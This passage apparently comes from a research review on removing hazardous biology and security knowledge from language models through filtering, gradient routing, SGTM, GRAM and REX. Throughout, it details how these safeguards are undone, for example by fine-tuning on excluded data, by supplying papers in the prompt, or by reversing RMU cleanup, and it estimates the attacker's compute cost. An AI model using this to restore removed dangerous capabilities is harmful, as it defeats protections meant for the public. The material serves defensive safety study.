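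Developers accept these losses because the documents a filter misses matter too. Shilov and colleagues found that a model's error on the excluded subject fell quickly once even a small share of the relevant text got past the filter. Methods that use removable parameters partly avoid this weakness.

Testing a filter on documents unlike the training data can hide both false positives and false negatives. Chen and colleagues compared six ways of finding harmful text, using examples that a language model had written. A large model given written instructions was the most accurate, but running it on every document would have taken too much compute, so they used it to recheck documents that a classifier needing less compute had flagged. A model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suggest this happened because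 real training documents differ from the synthetic examples.

Rathi and Radford tried to preserve more useful knowledge by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. If an article about hydroponic farming mentions foodborne illness in one sentence, their method can hide that sentence and keep the rest. For the same loss of medical knowledge, the model lost less knowledge of biology than it did when whole documents were removed.

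Token filtering also worked much better than document filtering at removing the target subject. The researchers measured how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered one with less than 1/7,000 of the training compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both effects grew with model size. After token filtering, the model could still learn to refuse medical questions while answering others, which eases the worry that a model must know a dangerous subject to recognize it.

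### Training against the excluded text

Developers normally discard the hazardous documents a filter finds, but they can also train the model against them. O'Brien and colleagues tried a version of this by rewriting biology papers with false information and adding them to the training data. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on hazardous questions. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

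In DETER, a more direct approach, Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of a collection of educational web pages and trained models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that raised the model's error on the most clearly medical of the excluded documents. The extra steps added about 2% to the computation.

To test the result, they trained each model further on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how much medical text this took.

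| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | DETER | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.47 million tokens | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 1.58 million tokens | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens | 20.4 |

The trend is encouraging because most safeguards added after training don't improve this way as models get larger. At the largest model size, applying RMU to a filtered model raised the requirement only to 0.15 million tokens, and token filtering raised it to 0.23 million. DETER had a small effect on general text.

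Even the largest of these amounts, 2.09 million tokens, is only about 0.01% of what the biggest model was originally trained on, and every model eventually caught up. On medical exam questions, DETER's advantage over token filtering had also disappeared by the end of the further training.

Glarou and Jaggi use medicine as a stand-in for hazardous biology because models this small can learn a measurable amount of it. They do not claim that the results carry over to dangerous capabilities or to larger models. Hazardous biology is much narrower than medicine and closely related to many harmless subjects, so choosing the text to train against could be harder, and any harmless text included by mistake would train the model against something useful.

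DETER's models had more exposure to medical text than models that were only filtered, yet they took longer to learn medicine afterwards, so slow relearning can't be just a measure of how little exposure a model has had to a subject. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) similarly disputes that missing information alone explains the slow recovery of the Deep Ignorance models. The Wikipedia test is still good evidence that those models lack the knowledge, but the number of training steps they withstood is a less reliable guide to how much they lack.

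### Evo 2 and other biological models

Filtering should be easier when the training data comes with good labels. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on genomes rather than text. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including plants, animals and humans). *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes the exclusion as deliberate. Genome databases record which organism a sequence comes from, so the developers did not need to infer a document's subject from its words.

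Later testing found that leaving hazardous data out of training does not by itself durably prevent the model from gaining some hazardous abilities.

Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without the exclusion. To measure the effect of such a filter, they trained protein models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting properties of viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins largely intact. The gap grew with model size. But further training on the excluded data restored almost all of the lost performance, and the computing cost under $80 for the largest model.

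Good labels therefore solve only part of the problem. The models did not readily acquire the ability from other proteins, so it did depend on the excluded data, as it must for filtering to make sense. But most of the relevant protein data is public, so anyone can use it to reverse the filter. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the data or to the models. The cost of collecting suitable documents may be a real obstacle for text about hazardous biology, as O'Brien and colleagues hope, but the cost of collecting data for these protein models was close to zero.

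### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtered models can still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of hazardous-biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract containing the answer. Filtering had removed knowledge of the subject but not the general ability to find information in a text, which a useful language model needs.

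It is debatable how much this weakens the safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could also read it without a model. They also designed the questions so that a nonexpert with the abstract could answer them easily. The test therefore shows that a filtered model can pick out a stated fact, but not whether it could explain a difficult paper or combine several into a plan, which is where a model would help a nonexpert most. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of defenses withstood further training and supplied text together.

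Filtering also works better against some kinds of harm than others. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained without toxic and other harmful text, and found them only slightly more resistant to further training than unfiltered models. Their explanation is that a model needs precise facts from a small set of documents to help with hazardous biology, but needs no special knowledge to be abusive or go along with a harmful request. This fits the Thinking Machines proposal about specific findings in biology.

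Computer security fits that description less well. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also limiting defensive work, since the two are closely linked. They also ask whether models can infer dangerous knowledge from documents that a filter correctly passes as harmless. Barez and colleagues have a similar worry about unlearning, that a model could rebuild a capability it had unlearned.

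## Training knowledge into removable parts: gradient routing, SGTM and GRAM

Developers who filter data or unlearn knowledge usually still train the model in the ordinary way, which lets every document change every weight. A developer could instead train the model so that chosen knowledge collects in parameters set aside for it, delete those parameters before release, and keep the complete model for vetted users. This approach, called imposed localization, is the strongest challenge to the second premise because it suggests that knowledge spreads through the backbone as a result of the usual training method, which developers can change.

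### Choosing which weights learn from which text

Ordinary training adjusts the weights in the same way as fine-tuning. After the model makes its prediction in the forward pass, the program runs a backward pass to compute a gradient for each weight, a number that shows how a small change to that weight would affect the error. The program then uses the gradients to adjust the weights.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) added a mask to the backward pass. The mask multiplies the gradients by numbers that the developer chooses for each piece of text, usually 1 or 0. A 1 lets the text change the weights as usual, and a 0 stops it. The forward pass stays the same, so the model can still use all its weights to predict.

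In a small gradient routing experiment, researchers trained a model with 303 million parameters and masked the gradients whenever the next word was "California". In 13 of the 20 layers, the mask let those predictions train only the weights that write to one particular number in each vector. After training, the vocabulary entries most closely tied to that number included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the mask had applied only to "California". Changing that number while the model was running made it write about California.

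They tested the method on virology with a 0.7-billion-parameter model. In each of the first eight layers, they reserved 80 MLP neurons for 20 tokens common in virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine". After training, they deleted those neurons and repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general web text. They then trained it for 20 steps on two texts from the hazardous-biology collection behind WMDP, to see how much virology knowledge would return. The table gives the increase in prediction error compared with the model before deletion.

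| Test text | Right after deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous-biology collection | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| The same, not counting the 20 reserved tokens | +1.638 | +0.171 |
| General web text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

Deleting the neurons damaged the whole model, with slightly more harm to general text than to virology. Virology came out worse only after the repair, when its remaining damage was nearly six times that of general text. Encouragingly, the effect extended beyond the 20 reserved tokens. But two texts are a very weak attack, and an increase of 0.182 is only about 7% of the original error. The test shows that gradient routing can put some knowledge of a subject in a chosen part of the model, but it is poor evidence that the rest lacked that knowledge.

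### SGTM on Wikipedia

Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), which Shilov and colleagues published in December 2025, is a stricter version of the same idea. It reserves part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In the main test, it reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. The model had 16 layers and a width of 1,024, so the reserved part came to about 4.2 million of its 254 million weights, or less than 2%.

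The developer sorts the training text into three groups and treats each one differently.

| Text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labeled as not biology | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

Blocking biology text from updating the ordinary weights keeps its content out of them. Switching off the reserved weights on other text trains the rest of the model to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which removes their contents from the file.

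Cloud and colleagues masked the signals between layers in only some of the layers. This disturbed the learning of other weights and still let some information from the unwanted text into the rest of the model. SGTM computes the gradients normally in every layer, then discards those for weights that a text is not allowed to change.

Shilov and colleagues ran the test on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, 3.7% of which Wikipedia's own topic classifier labeled as biology. They treated a random tenth of the remaining text as reliably free of biology and the other nine tenths as unlabeled. They compared the resulting model with two models trained on filtered data, one without the biology articles and the other without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry, or earth and environment.

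SGTM removed more biology knowledge than either filter. The finished model predicted biology text about as well as an ordinary model trained with 99% less compute, while the filtered models matched one trained with 95% to 96% less. On general subjects such as history and culture, the SGTM model did about as well as an ordinary model trained with 5% or 6% less compute (the paper gives both figures). The filtered models got slightly better at general subjects because the training time saved on biology went to other topics.

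The loss from SGTM was considerably larger on neighboring subjects. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, it was equivalent to 38% of the compute, compared with 7% for the narrow filter and 67% for the broad one. A developer using SGTM to remove biology would therefore give up a good deal of harmless scientific knowledge, though less than with the broad filter. This is roughly what we would expect from the second premise for closely related subjects.

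SGTM's removal withstood retraining about as well as filtering did. When Shilov and colleagues trained the finished model on biology again, it needed 92 million tokens to match an ordinary model. The broadly filtered model needed as many, and a model treated with RMU needed a seventh as many. The original training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so restoring the subject took roughly two thirds as much text as teaching it had. However, the SGTM model improved faster at first than a narrowly filtered model of equal general ability, which the researchers read as a sign that part of the removal was superficial.

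Before deletion, the complete SGTM model, which the developer would keep, was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute, because less than 2% of its weights held the whole subject. A vaccine laboratory would have little use for this version. The researchers also tried reserving more neurons and letting biology text change the embeddings and half of each MLP. Before deletion, the resulting model was as good at biology as an ordinary one trained with 30% less compute. After deletion, it was only as good as one trained with 88% less. This looser setting is much closer to real withholding, in which a developer has a capable model and publishes a reduced one.

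### Why unlabeled text ends up in the reserved weights

If a filter misses a document, the whole model trains on it. With gradient routing, much of what the model learns from a missed document can still end up in the reserved weights. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption and propose a three-step explanation.

1. Labeled text about a subject teaches the reserved weights to recognize and predict things that matter for that subject.
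2. When the model reads an unlabeled text on the same subject, the reserved weights are active and already predict much of it correctly.
3. Little error remains, so the other weights receive little pressure to learn the subject.

The tokens that gathered around "California" are an example of this effect. Shilov and colleagues measured it more carefully by training a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removing the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the removable part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled Spanish. This leakage shrank as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

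Without any mask, Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the reserved weights, relative to the size of those weights, than English text did. In the ordinary weights, English text produced only slightly larger relative gradients than Spanish text, so the measurements fit the explanation but don't fully confirm it.

Spanish and English are unusually easy to separate because they share few words, whereas hazardous virology shares most of its vocabulary with harmless virology. Absorption might therefore also draw harmless knowledge into the reserved weights, which may partly explain the 38% loss on subjects close to biology.

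### GRAM: a module for each subject

SGTM divides the existing layers into two parts. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add new parts instead. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), keeps the ordinary MLP in each layer as a core and places a much smaller MLP beside it for every sensitive subject. In their main test, the output of a layer was

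output = core(x) + m₁ × virology(x) + m₂ × cybersecurity(x) + m₃ × nuclear physics(x) + m₄ × Lisp(x)

Here x is the vector that enters the layer, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Unlike an MoE model, GRAM has no router, because the developer decides which modules are on. Four modules allow 16 combinations from one training run. Lisp, a programming language, stood in for a company's private code. To withhold virology, a developer would leave the virology module out of the download, much as it would leave out an image decoder.

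On virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module learns from all of this text, while the core, the attention weights and the embeddings learn from only part of it (half, in the main test), so the core can still pick up some virology. On general text, the core learns as usual, and a fifth of the time the program also switches on a random module so that the core works equally well with and without one.

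#### Reading a compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios. They first record how an ordinary model's error on a subject falls during training. They then find the point on that curve where the ordinary model had the same error as the model under test:

compute ratio = training steps the ordinary model needed to reach this error / training steps it needed to reach its own final error

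Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps and ends with an error of 2.0 on virology papers. A model without its virology module has an error of 2.1, which the ordinary model reached at step 6,000. The compute ratio is 6,000 / 10,000 = 0.6, so the model without the module predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary one did after 60% of its training.

A model that has never seen a virology paper can have a ratio well above 0, because much of the error on such a paper comes from grammar, common words and general science, which the model also learns from other text. The 60% figure is therefore not the share of the knowledge that the model has. The ratio also measures how well the model predicts text, not how useful it is to someone with a task. Roland and colleagues note that prediction error is a strong guide to performance on tasks but may not capture it fully.

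The table shows their results for a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. Each removed "subject" was a story topic, such as alien encounters. The table includes the unlearning method MaxEnt and LoRA adapters, which are small matrices that a developer trains alongside a frozen model. The last column gives the ratio after brief fine-tuning on the removed topics.

| Method | Other stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
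|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had never seen, because children's stories are so similar. GRAM came very close to the filtered models, but the unlearned model regained almost everything it had lost.

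With the stories, when text on a sensitive topic never changed the core, the ratio was 0.69 for removed topics and 0.88 for kept ones. When it always did, the ratios rose to 0.89 and 1.04. Letting sensitive text change the core makes better use of that text but makes removal less clean, so the developer has to choose a setting that balances the two.

#### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

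The main test used a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general web text, code and research papers. Each of the four sensitive subjects had about 40 million tokens (0.25% of the total) and its own module of 49 million parameters.

A single GRAM training run produced ratios close to those of five separate runs on filtered data, for general text, kept subjects and removed subjects alike. MaxEnt also lowered the ratios for removed subjects, but fine-tuning mostly reversed this. In a few example sentences, deleting a GRAM module raised the error mainly on specialist words such as "latency" and "fission" and barely affected the words around them.

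Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and compared GRAM with filtering when only virology was kept. GRAM performed similarly to filtering at every size, and both methods removed the other subjects more completely in larger models. This is probably because most of a small model's capacity goes to general language, which any text can teach, while a larger model also learns details that only the specialist text contains. The two largest sizes had one run each, and GRAM's score on the kept subject was unusually high at 5 billion parameters. The researchers attribute that score to a change in how the program combined gradients.

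The larger models also appeared to resist fine-tuning better, but the attack became weaker as the models grew. The fine-tuning always used about half a million tokens from each removed subject, which was more than a fifth of the subject's original training text for the 50-million-parameter model but only about 0.2% for the 5-billion-parameter model. By comparison, O'Brien and colleagues used up to 305 million tokens against their filtered models. Roland and colleagues say their attack represents a limited adversary, and they expect more data or compute to bring back part of what they removed, as it would in a filtered model. The amount of data and compute a determined attacker would need to restore the knowledge GRAM removed is therefore still unknown.

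#### When half the labels are missing

In a test on models with 400 million parameters, GRAM did better than filtering when Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels. The filtered model trained on all the unlabeled text, because the developer could not tell which parts to remove. GRAM also trained on this text, with every module on and every weight being updated.

After the researchers deleted all four modules, GRAM's average ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. The filtered model predicted those subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training, so filtering with half-complete labels had left most of the knowledge it was meant to remove. GRAM's general ability was slightly lower, with a ratio of 0.96 compared with 0.99 for filtering.

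Absorption is the most plausible explanation, though Roland and colleagues have not tested it directly. If it holds in large models, it is a serious advantage, since no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly. But in this test, text without a label was identified as unlabeled during training. A real classifier can confidently mark a hazardous paper as harmless, and GRAM would then train the core on it as general text. SGTM is less exposed to this mistake because it can treat most text classified as harmless as unlabeled, as it did on Wikipedia.

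### Building the removable part separately

With complete labels, a simpler method did about as well as GRAM. Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model on general text alone, froze it, and then trained one LoRA adapter for each sensitive subject. The method's ratios were close to those of GRAM and filtering. At 100 million parameters, they swapped the two designs, building GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and the simpler method's adapters as small MLPs. The swap made little difference, and the results depended instead on when and how each part was trained.

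For an open release, the developer would publish the filtered model and keep the adapters private. The public weights would not have been trained on the sensitive text, except where it was mislabeled. Qwen's speech component and Llama's unpublished speech networks had a similar advantage over Chameleon's image output, because their developers built them largely or entirely apart from the language model. GRAM did better than the adapters when labels were missing. It also did better when several subjects had to be enabled at once, because the adapters interfered with one another. The test may also have favored adapters, because they can run out of capacity when a subject has much more than 40 million tokens of text.

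*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) took separate training further, and the researchers' institute, Ai2, released the weights. FlexOlmo is an MoE model with 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active. The researchers started with an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of public web text. For each of seven further collections, including news, code and mathematics, they froze this model and trained a new expert on 50 billion tokens. They wanted to let owners of private data contribute an expert without handing over the data, and withdraw the expert later. They did not design FlexOlmo to control hazardous knowledge.

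Text from one collection changes only that collection's expert and its entry in the router, so removing both removes everything the collection contributed. This is a stronger guarantee than GRAM's. Removable parts of this kind can also hold a lot of ability. On mathematics tests, for example, the public model scored 8.2 and the full model 48.5. But in news writing, the public model scored 76.0 without the news collection, close to the full model's 80.7. Removing the news expert lowered the score only a little, because general web text had taught most of the skill. The same could happen with a hazardous subject whose basics appear throughout ordinary science.

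In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) aim at much smaller units. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model in which each of Wikipedia's roughly 6 million articles had its own pattern of neurons. Every MLP had 500 neurons shared by all articles and a pool of 8,000 others, from which a random-number generator picked 100 for each article based on its title. No mask blocks the shared neurons' gradients, but facts found in only one article still collect in the pool, because the shared neurons are constantly changing to fit other articles while the article's own neurons face much less interference.

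When the researchers switched off an article's pattern, the model lost most facts found only in that article and kept those that also appeared in others. Its behavior closely matched that of a model trained without the article. In a second experiment, they treated the Harry Potter books as one source. With that source switched off, the model relearned the books about as slowly as a model never trained on them, while ordinary unlearning failed within 10 steps.

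This design suits a publisher who wants one book removed. It is less suited to hazardous knowledge, because a dangerous finding that appears in several papers would survive the removal of any one of them. A developer would have to group all the relevant papers into one source before training. Switching a pattern off would also not be enough for an open release, since anyone with the weights could switch it on again. The developer would have to set the pattern's neurons to zero, and in the Wikipedia model each neuron in the pool also serves about 75,000 articles. Ghosal and colleagues describe this permanent removal, but in their experiments they replaced the unwanted pattern with that of the most similar remaining source.

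### Subjects that overlap

All these experiments removed something fairly broad or easy to recognize, such as biology, virology or a series of novels. GRAM's virology module presumably contains what vaccine researchers need along with anything dangerous, so a developer who deletes it loses both. Roland and colleagues accept that when an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method. Cloud and colleagues make the same point about biological weapons, which draw on much of ordinary biology, but argue that routing might still offer a better trade-off than filtering.

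The loss may be acceptable for biology. An open model that is weak in virology can still write software and teach history, and the developer can offer the module to laboratories it trusts. Roland and colleagues suggest that developers could delete sensitive modules before an open release. The second premise then looks too strong as a general claim, because a developer who plans ahead can give a broad subject its own weights. A narrower version still holds, since nobody has shown that a developer can do this for the hazardous part of a subject alone.

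Computer security knowledge is harder to isolate in a removable module. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from research papers on security, networks and operating systems, while the core learned from 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code. Deleting the module removes much of what those papers taught but leaves the programming skill, which Barez and colleagues expect a model could use to write a working exploit. A developer could route more code into the module, but that would make the public model worse at programming, and programming is one of the main reasons people download such models.

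The developer also has to choose the subjects before training, so GRAM offers no easy way to remove a danger discovered later. Most models are then trained further to follow instructions and reason through problems. Roland and colleagues do not know whether this would strengthen or weaken the separation, and Ghosal and colleagues leave the same question open for their design. If this further training included virology problems and updated all the weights, some of the module's knowledge could move into the core. Roland and colleagues had also not tested GRAM at the scale of frontier models or in production, and they warn that developers may prefer to avoid its added complexity.

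## Moving knowledge out of a finished model: the REX experiment

In October 2026, Jin and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory published a method for developers who have already trained a model and so can't use SGTM or GRAM. REX, short for "Relocating into Removable Experts", adds new experts to an MoE model, steers hazardous text into them and deletes those experts before release. If this worked completely, a developer could move hazardous knowledge into a separate file even after ordinary training had spread it through the backbone.

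The researchers tried REX on three open-weight models, once for biology and once for computer security. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Intern-S2 have 40 layers with 256 experts per layer, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B has 30 layers with 128 experts per layer. For each token, a layer runs the eight experts that the router scores highest, plus one MLP that processes every token.

### Copying experts and redirecting text

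REX first counts how often the router picks each expert on hazardous text and on general text, then ranks the experts by the difference between the two percentages. Suppose the router picks one expert for 40% of hazardous tokens and 39% of general ones, and another for 12% and 2%. The first expert handles more hazardous text, but it is a generalist, with a difference of only 1 percentage point. The second ranks higher because its difference is 10 points. In each layer, REX copies the eight experts with the largest difference, along with their rows in the router.

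These copies add little to the model's size. DeepInfra's *Qwen3.5 35B A3B*, a model card, lists a model width of 2,048 and a vector of 512 numbers inside each expert. If an expert has the usual three matrices, it contains 3 × 2,048 × 512 = 3.1 million weights. Eight copies in each of 40 layers would then add about 1 billion weights to the model's 35 billion.

The eight originals stay in the model, but REX scales them down by a fixed factor, 0.5 for biology in Qwen3.5. At full strength, they would compete with the copies for hazardous text. Setting them to zero would badly damage the model's general ability.

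The model then trains on both kinds of text. For biology in Qwen3.5, the training used 164 million tokens from the hazardous-biology collection behind WMDP and 109 million from educational web pages.

| Text | Experts that can run | Weights that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | All | New experts and router |
| General | Original experts only | Original experts and router |

All other weights, including attention, the embeddings and the output head, stay fixed. The original experts are still trained on other text but no longer on hazardous biology, so they should gradually forget the hazardous biology. REX depends on this kind of forgetting, which researchers normally try to prevent.

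Two penalties teach the router where to send each kind of text. A layer adds up the outputs of its eight chosen experts, each multiplied by a share that the router assigns, and the shares add up to 1. If z is the average total share of the new experts, the first penalty for biology in Qwen3.5 is

6 × max(0, 0.75 − z) on hazardous text, and max(0, z − 0.02) on general text

The penalty is zero once the new experts' share on hazardous text reaches 75%. At a share of 60%, it is 6 × 0.15 = 0.9. The other penalty affects which experts run, since an expert with a tiny share still affects the output if it ranks in the top eight. On general text, this penalty pushes every new expert's score below that of the eighth-best original expert, by a margin of 0.1.

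The router learned the division fairly well. Across the three models, the new experts' share on hazardous biology text rose from 17–27% to 65–76%. Their share on general text was much lower, but in Intern-S2 it was still 20.2%, ten times the intended ceiling.

"Relocating" overstates what REX did in some of these runs. According to the training settings in the appendix, the new experts for biology in Qwen3.5 had a learning rate of zero, so they learned nothing from the 164 million hazardous tokens and remained copies of existing experts with a little random noise added. The new experts also had a learning rate of zero in all three computer-security runs. In these cases, REX duplicated some experts, weakened the originals and changed the routing. The new experts learned from hazardous text only in the biology runs on Intern-S2 and Gemma 4.

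### What deletion removes and what cleanup hides

After this training, the developer produces the public model in four steps.

1. Delete the new experts and their router rows, and keep a private copy of them.
2. Clean up the remaining model with RMU, which changes MLP weights in three of the early layers.
3. Put the private experts back and post-train the whole model, so that it learns to follow instructions.
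4. Delete the experts again and publish what is left. Authorized users can have the complete model.

The table gives WMDP biology scores, in percent, before any post-training. The cleanup-only row is a control in which Jin and colleagues applied the same RMU recipe to the original model.

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted, no cleanup | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
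| Cleanup alone | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| New experts deleted, then cleanup | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| New experts put back into the cleaned model | 80.8 | 61.9 | 71.0 |

Deletion alone left most of the knowledge in place. Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 kept about two thirds of their original margin over the 25 points expected from guessing, and Gemma 4 kept 84%. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the knowledge stays in the original experts, where forgetting is incomplete, and some in attention and other weights that REX never trains. More training might lower the score below 62.9%. But the low scores that REX reports before post-training depend heavily on RMU, which in earlier experiments hid knowledge without removing it.

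Putting the experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that the new experts hold the hazardous knowledge. It's good evidence that the developer can recover the full ability, but the 48.4-point gain overstates how much of that ability only the experts contained. Before the cleanup, deleting the same experts lowered the score from 81.8% to 62.9%, a loss of 18.9 points. The other 30 or so points come from questions that the rest of the model could answer without the experts until RMU disrupted three layers. The returned experts may give hazardous text a route around the disrupted weights.

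A control on Intern-S2 shows that it mattered which experts were deleted. Jin and colleagues kept the new experts and instead deleted eight random original experts from every layer, repeating this with five random seeds. The biology score averaged 78.9%, close to the 79.4% before deletion, while deleting the new experts lowered it to 64.3%. Scores on MMLU, the general exam, were about equal either way. The random experts had no special connection to biology, though, so this control can't separate the effect of REX's training from the effect of deleting experts that already specialized in the subject.

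Another test on Intern-S2 used only SGTM's rule about which text can change which weights, without the routing penalties or the block on new experts during general text. Deletion left a score of 68.4%, only four points higher than with the full recipe. Deleting the experts lowered the score by 15.8 points in the simpler version and 15.1 in the full one, so the additional steps didn't concentrate more of the ability in the removable part. The full recipe ended with a lower score because the complete model had already lost a few points before the deletion.

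### Damage to ordinary biology and medicine

Qwen3.5's overall MMLU score fell from 82.4% to 77.2% after deletion and cleanup, but the loss was very uneven across subjects. Jin and colleagues separated the ten biology and health subjects, which make up 15% of the questions, from the rest. The table gives scores for the original model, the model after deletion and cleanup, and the public model after post-training.

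| Model | Biology and health | All other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 86.9 → 66.9 → 72.8 | 81.7 → 79.0 → 79.7 |
| Intern-S2 | 88.7 → 68.2 → 76.8 | 84.4 → 83.2 → 83.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 81.5 → 59.8 → 66.5 | 73.1 → 70.3 → 71.2 |

A loss of 20 points in biology and health would matter to a medical student or a company building software for clinics, even after post-training restored some of it. Developers could reasonably accept this loss for a safer release, but they would be withholding a lot of ordinary medical knowledge along with the hazardous material.

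Cleanup alone, by contrast, lowered Intern-S2's WMDP biology score to 33.3% but left its score on neighboring subjects at 85.8%, about three points below the original. Jin and colleagues conclude that cleanup suppresses answers to the target test, whereas deletion also removes neighboring knowledge. If so, RMU seems more precise partly because it removes less knowledge.

These results support the second premise for closely related subjects, though the choice of data may have increased the overlap. The hazardous collection consists of biology papers that contain plenty of ordinary science, and the general text came from educational web pages rather than a dedicated collection of harmless biology. REX therefore had little data showing which parts of biology to keep. Harmless biology papers did not help RMU, but they might help a method that moves text between experts.

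### Whether the developer or the downloader does the fine-tuning

The main claim for REX is that its removal of knowledge lasts. Jin and colleagues report that 250 million tokens of fine-tuning raised Qwen3.5's biology score only from 32.4% to 42.8%. The researchers kept the private experts in the model during the fine-tuning and removed them afterwards.

Only the developer can do this, because someone who downloads the public model doesn't have the private experts and has to start any fine-tuning from the reduced model. Jin and colleagues also tested a version of that fine-tuning, and the difference is large. All scores below are percentages, measured after training on the same 250 million tokens in the same order.

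| What happened before and after fine-tuning | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup alone, then fine-tuning | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| Deletion and cleanup, then fine-tuning without the experts | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuning with the experts present, then deletion | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

For someone who downloads the model, Qwen3.5 therefore goes from 32.4% to about 63%, not 43%. That is almost exactly the 62.9% that remained after deletion alone, before any cleanup. Intern-S2 shows the same pattern, with 64.6% after fine-tuning and 64.3% after deletion alone. The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning undid the cleanup but not the deletion. Gemma 4 fits this less well. Its score stayed well below the 70.2% that remained after deletion alone, so some of the cleanup probably lasted.

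After a downloader fine-tunes the public model, it still scores 19 to 23 points below the original model, while models treated only with the cleanup return to within 8 points of it. Knowledge can therefore be partly moved out of a model after training, and the change survives ordinary fine-tuning better than RMU does. But the public model still contains much of the knowledge in weights that it uses for other things, and training on unrelated instructions is enough to recover it.

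That training also takes fairly little compute. By the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token, training Qwen3.5, which has 3 billion active weights, on 250 million tokens takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. An A100 running at 40% of its peak speed would take about ten hours. The real figure would be higher, because a model this size doesn't fit on one A100 and MoE training is often less efficient, but it's much closer to the four processor-hours Anole took than to the compute needed to train a new model.

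Even this experiment doesn't quite match what a downloader would do. The researchers fine-tuned the reduced model before it had learned to follow instructions, but the intended public release has already been through post-training. They did not fine-tune that release further, so nobody knows whether its 42.8% would hold or also climb toward 63%.

Roland and colleagues did not know whether post-training would weaken the separation that GRAM creates. The better result in the developer's version is still useful because it partly answers that question for the kind of separation REX creates. Training with the removable experts in place preserved most of the original reduction in Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, but only about half of it in Intern-S2.

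Jin and colleagues attribute this to the router, which sends hazardous text to the removable experts, so removing them also removes whatever the model learned from that text. That may be part of the explanation, but they had taken the life-science material out of the instruction data, so there should have been little hazardous biology to route. Another possible explanation is similar to the absorption that Cloud and colleagues described. While the private experts supply the signals that the cleaned layers no longer produce, training may repair those layers less.

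A developer could also avoid the problem by removing the knowledge after post-training. The downloader's fine-tuning would then be the only fine-tuning that could bring the knowledge back, and the scores near 63% would be more relevant.

### Against nine unlearning methods

Jin and colleagues compared REX with nine unlearning methods, including a separately tuned RMU, on all three models and both subjects. They counted a method as collapsed if it cut any of four general test scores by more than half. Two of the nine collapsed in all six cases. One of these was gradient ascent, which raises the model's error on hazardous text. In Qwen3.5, it lowered the biology score to the level of guessing, but the model also got every question wrong on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

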